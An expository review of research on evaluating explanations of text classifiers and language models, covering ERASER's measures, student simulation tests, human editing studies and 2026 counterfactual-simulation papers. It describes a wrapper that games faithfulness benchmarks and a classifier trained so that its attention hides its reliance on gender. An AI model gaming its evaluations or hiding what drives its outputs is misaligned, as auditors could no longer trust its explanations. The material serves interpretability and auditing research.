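comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent sure that a review is positive. If deleting the highlighted words lowers this to 58 percent, comprehensiveness is 0.32. A high value suggests that the prediction depended on those words. If the classifier is 84 percent sure when it sees only the highlighted words, sufficiency is 0.06. A low value suggests that those words were enough for the prediction. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation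 with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results.

Pruthi and colleagues applied both measures to their film-review classifier:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Attention | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Layer conductance | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random tokens | 0.04 | 0.29 |

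LIME ranks first on both measures, although it had hardly helped the BERT student. The researchers attribute this to LIME learning from altered copies of a text, since both measures also feed the classifier altered texts. They also object that the altered reviews are unlike the training data, as others had already objected about erasing words.

A defender of LIME could use this argument in its favor, saying that if relying on a word means that the output changes when the word is removed, LIME does well because it measures the right thing. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, LIME scored better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129 for attention), while attention agreed better with human highlights. They took this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

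The student test and the deletion measures agree only moderately, with an average τ of 0.39, and they showed no agreement for the large BERT student trained through attention. It is impossible to tell from them which is right about faithfulness, because both lack an independent record of what the classifier relied on. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

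### Thirty people as students

Explanations are usually meant for people, so Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations of the classifier's outputs, and had to guess its output on the other 20. Three groups of workers saw highlights chosen by LIME, by attention or at random. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Otherwise workers could have done well by judging only the sentiment.

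Workers who saw random highlights guessed 75 percent of the outputs correctly, against 69 percent with attention and 68 percent with LIME. None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups were small and individual workers varied widely, so the result doesn't show that random highlights are better or that attention is useless to people. It also doesn't support the idea that the ranking from student networks carries over to human readers.

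The researchers suspect that people can't learn to simulate a model from a few fixed examples. In the main experiment, the networks had at least 1,000 reviews to learn from, and their test reviews weren't selected for the teacher's mistakes. The human and automated tests therefore also differed in difficulty. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats the gap between the two results as confirmation that the automated test doesn't reproduce what a human study measures. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Siddhant Arora, Pruthi, Lipton and others let people edit the texts and watch the output change, and also found no gain in simulation accuracy.

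### Why attention can rank first and still mislead

Within about a year, Pruthi, Lipton and their co-authors had shown that attention can hide what a classifier uses and that it helps students more than most other attributions do. The findings are compatible because they concern different models. Pruthi and colleagues trained the classifiers in "Learning to Deceive" with a loss penalty meant to move attention away from the words the classifiers used. The film-review teacher had ordinary training, without such a penalty.

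Neither paper runs the student test on a manipulated classifier, so it is unclear whether the test would expose one, and there is some reason to doubt it. The BiLSTM that used gender to tell surgeons from physicians gave gender words almost no attention. Its highlights would fall on words like "medicine", and attention regularisation would pull a student's attention towards those words and away from "Ms." The penalty put nearly the same pressure on the original classifier, which still used gender by passing the information through neighbouring words. A recurrent student could probably do the same, and learn to use gender from the teacher's outputs alone. Its simulation accuracy might then be about the same as without explanations.

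LIME got a similar score on the film reviews, though no one had tampered with it. An auditor who saw no gain from a company's explanations would have reason to distrust them, but could not tell whether the company was deliberately hiding something or had used an attribution method that didn't help this particular student.

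## Tests on people, benchmarks and language models, 2021 to 2026

The 30 crowdworkers who tried to predict a film-review classifier's output could study only fixed examples, and they had their own opinions about whether a review was positive. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora and colleagues designed a study that avoided both problems.

### Editing hotel reviews

The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do this correctly only about 60 percent of the time, while a linear model reached 87.8 percent and a BERT classifier 89.8 percent. Participants therefore couldn't predict the models' answers well by relying on their own judgement of the reviews.

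Each of 173 crowdworkers went through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes. They guessed the model's output, saw the true output and the model's confidence in it, and then had three minutes to try to flip the output by editing the review. The confidence updated as they edited, so they could test hunches, such as that mentions of family count as a sign of a fake review. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience, so workers could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. Every third review was a test without highlights.

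For BERT, some participants saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients during training. Others saw highlights from an imitator, a linear model that the researchers had trained on BERT's outputs for 13,700 other hotel reviews. The imitator matched BERT on 88.2 percent of those reviews. One group also saw the 20 words that the imitator associated most strongly with each of the two labels.

| Explanation of BERT | Outputs guessed correctly | Drop in confidence at test, in points | Outputs flipped at test |
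|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Imitator's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Imitator's coefficients and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly helped participants guess the models' outputs, including the linear model's. Participants who saw the linear model's actual coefficients guessed 54.5 percent of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for those who saw no explanation. This fits Lipton's 2016 argument that a linear model with very many features isn't simulatable.

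The methods' results differed on the editing task. The word lists clearly helped. The effect of the imitator's coefficients alone was not significant at the usual 5 percent level in the test phase, although the researchers count them as a success. The significance of the linear model's own coefficients is also unclear, because the text gives p < 0.05 but the table of estimates gives only p < 0.1.

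Participants used LIME's highlights, but the highlights didn't help them. The first word they replaced in a review was in LIME's top fifth 67 percent of the time, yet editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator. Integrated gradients helped while the highlights were on screen (a drop of 16.5 points, against 10.7 without them), but not after they were removed. Highlights can apparently help people edit the review they are looking at without teaching them much that they can use on the next one.

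The lists, by contrast, describe BERT's behaviour across reviews. No group received a list compiled from LIME or integrated gradients, so the advantage may come from having a general list rather than from the linear imitator. Knowing which words push BERT towards "genuine" also doesn't explain why it labelled a particular review as it did. Still, participants with the lists could influence BERT in a way the others couldn't, and most explanation methods haven't been shown to provide such a benefit.

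### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Studies like this are expensive, and researchers mostly use automatic scores to compare attribution methods. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when someone tries to raise those scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

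Their main target was ERASER's two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which track how a classifier's confidence changes after deleting the highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or all the other words (sufficiency). If a classifier is 70 percent confident in its label for a full review and 40 percent confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If its confidence without those words were zero, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest possible value for that review.

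Shortened texts are easy to recognise, so Hsia and colleagues were able to train a second BERT to detect whether an input was an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or a text without them. In the last two cases, it also detected which label the highlights were for. They then built a wrapper that passes ordinary texts to the original classifier unchanged, so the predictions and highlights stay the same. The wrapper outputs full confidence in the label when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when given a text without them.

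They also reversed the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better on both measures. If the confidence on the full text is *c*, comprehensiveness can be at most *c* and sufficiency at most 1 − *c*, so the two can add up to no more than 1. These are the results on film reviews:

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sum of both scores | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
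| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random highlights score twice as high as LIME does without it. On yes-or-no reading questions, the average sum rose from 0.05 to 0.88. But on two of the five datasets, the wrapped classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the correct labels, fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified an ordinary text as a shortened one.

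The second target was EVAL-X, a test that other researchers had designed to catch label leakage. This leakage can occur when one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone, because the choice of words can itself reveal the label. EVAL-X checks whether an independent model, trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, can also classify the text from the selected words.

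Hsia and colleagues beat this test by taking the predicted label and selecting the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the independent model was 83.7 percent accurate, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5 percent to avoid detection under their threshold. With 100 words, it reached 92.4 percent. Selections of one or five words were detected. The method uses nothing about the classifier except its output, so the selected words can't show how the classifier arrived at that output. They would probably still look convincing, since people expect to see words typical of positive reviews highlighted in a positive review.

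A researcher who compares several attribution methods on one ordinary classifier could fairly reply that nobody has wrapped it. Much the same defence applied to manipulated attention. It doesn't work when the people who want a high score also build the model, as they do on a public leaderboard or in an audit. Hsia and colleagues don't regard their methods as cheating, because benchmarks are meant to be optimised for. They conclude that these measures are unsuitable as benchmarks, but leave open the possibility of a better one. This wrapper doesn't affect the student test from 2020, because that test uses only whole texts.

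### An explanation has to be about other inputs

In *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, slides for a 2023 machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon, Lipton and Henry Chai point out that a model's behaviour at one exact input is just its output there. Anything more that an explanation offers must concern how the model behaves on other inputs. They ask which other inputs an explanation should cover, and how it should summarise the model's behaviour on them. LIME's explanation of a text, for instance, varies with how someone chooses the altered versions. They write that "most current saliency maps tell you nothing about the model" without further information.

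This argument leads naturally to a test called counterfactual simulation, which researchers now use for explanations that language models write about their own answers. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The observer does this with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The value of the explanation is the difference in accuracy.

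The student test withheld explanations during testing to prevent label leakage. Here the observer can keep the explanation, because it concerns a different question, whose answer the observer already knows in both conditions. This test also doesn't require training a student.

The largest of the recent studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), is favourable to models' explanations. It tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions describe a person by a few features and ask for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question in each pair describes another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Five language models served as observers.

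Since an observer who already does well has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, observers were right 71.2 percent of the time without explanations and 81.4 percent with them. That improvement of 10.3 points, out of a possible 28.8, is a normalised gain of 36 percent. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for a small Gemma model from Google. Size mattered among the weakest models, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

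An explanation can produce a positive gain without describing what the model did. Observers without explanations expected the model to change its answer too often. One of them predicted a different answer in 39 percent of the cases where the model had kept its answer, and explanations reduced this to 20 percent. Any text that made the first answer sound well-founded might have prevented some of these errors.

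Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did slightly better in every family. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. For Gemma, it was 35.0 percent and 33.2 percent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings, so most of what helped the observers was a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

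Despite the average gains, for 6 to 15 percent of the questions, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6 percent on average, and explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions there significantly worse.

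### People gain more confidence than accuracy

Mayne and colleagues used no human observers, but Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers. Explanations raised a weaker model observer's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15.

The 28 human participants went from 61.4 to 63.4 percent accuracy when they saw GPT-4's explanations. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. This large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is closer to what Lipton warned about in 2016 than to an improvement for people too, as Hong and Roth describe it. Some participants first guessed correctly, then changed their minds because of a convincing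 detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

The model observers were also a poor substitute for people, agreeing with the human predictions only about 60 percent of the time. Human accuracy also depended on how the researchers changed the questions, rising by 6 points when they added context and falling by 2 when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. The answer to Lipton and Chai's question of which other inputs should count therefore affects the result as well as the theory.

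Later in 2026, Hong and Roth compared written explanations with attributions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They turned the attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a GPT-5 model predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers the GPT-5 model predicted exactly.

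| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Highlighting individual tokens, as most earlier attribution research did, was useless here. Post-hoc justifications helped little, although in the January study they had helped as much as step-by-step reasoning. Even the reasoning was only partly specific to the model that wrote it, since Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

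Hong and Roth then ran a version of Pruthi and colleagues' student test. They trained a smaller model on each model's answers, with or without its explanations, and only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. Attributions that had helped an observer who could read them did not reliably help a student learn. A method's rank therefore depends on whether the test measures how much explanations help while they are available or how much a student retains from them.

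Of the four 2026 papers on counterfactual simulation, only this one reuses the student test. Mayne and colleagues cite *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* but not Lipton's experiments with Pruthi. The January paper cites neither, and shares with Lipton's work only the idea that explanations should help people predict what a model will do.

### Explanations that mislead strong observers

The fourth paper, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), also cites neither Lipton nor Pruthi, and its results are much less favourable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then used experiments to find its cause. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names suggested a range that the code didn't produce. When an automated investigator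 renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

Each investigation produces claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are hard to recognise as false because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

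Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five observers of different strength. None of the observers judged the claims better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. They then trained both models on the investigators' findings, so that the models would name causes and supporting experiments. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, who could already judge many claims from the conversation. The trained explanations gave these strong observers specific predictions that were often wrong.

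In a separate test, the researchers took online posts asking whether the author had behaved badly and added the user's own opinion. After training, the smaller Qwen model attributed its answer to that opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82 percent of the cases where it had made little or no difference. Before training, the model's explanations had almost never mentioned the opinion. The training had taught the model to give a kind of explanation that is often right, but not to recognize when it is right.

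Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, and there is good evidence for this. Both teams tested Qwen 3 8B, whose explanations had a normalised gain of 29 percent on Mayne and colleagues' structured questions but gave no benefit on the odd behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied. Mayne and colleagues' results also varied between datasets, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. An explanation of a medical judgement can mention most of the few features that might change. In a long conversation, the cause may be a parameter name that nobody would think to mention, and Karvonen and colleagues selected cases that were unexpected.

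The strength of the observers probably matters too. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the weakest observer gained 11.9 points and the strongest gained 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues included a much stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.8. But observer strength can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help the weak observers either. Nobody has yet given the same observers both kinds of task.

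In these cases, Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none worked better than reading the conversation. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output stated the connection for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

Narrower training worked better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change its behaviour. It answered yes for 82 percent of the posts where removing the user's opinion did change its behaviour, and for 9 percent of those where it didn't. The model could therefore learn to tell the two apart, even though its free-form explanations did not. In a further experiment, a different model trained on the same data predicted the Qwen model's behaviour just as well,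 so the result was not a sign of self-knowledge.
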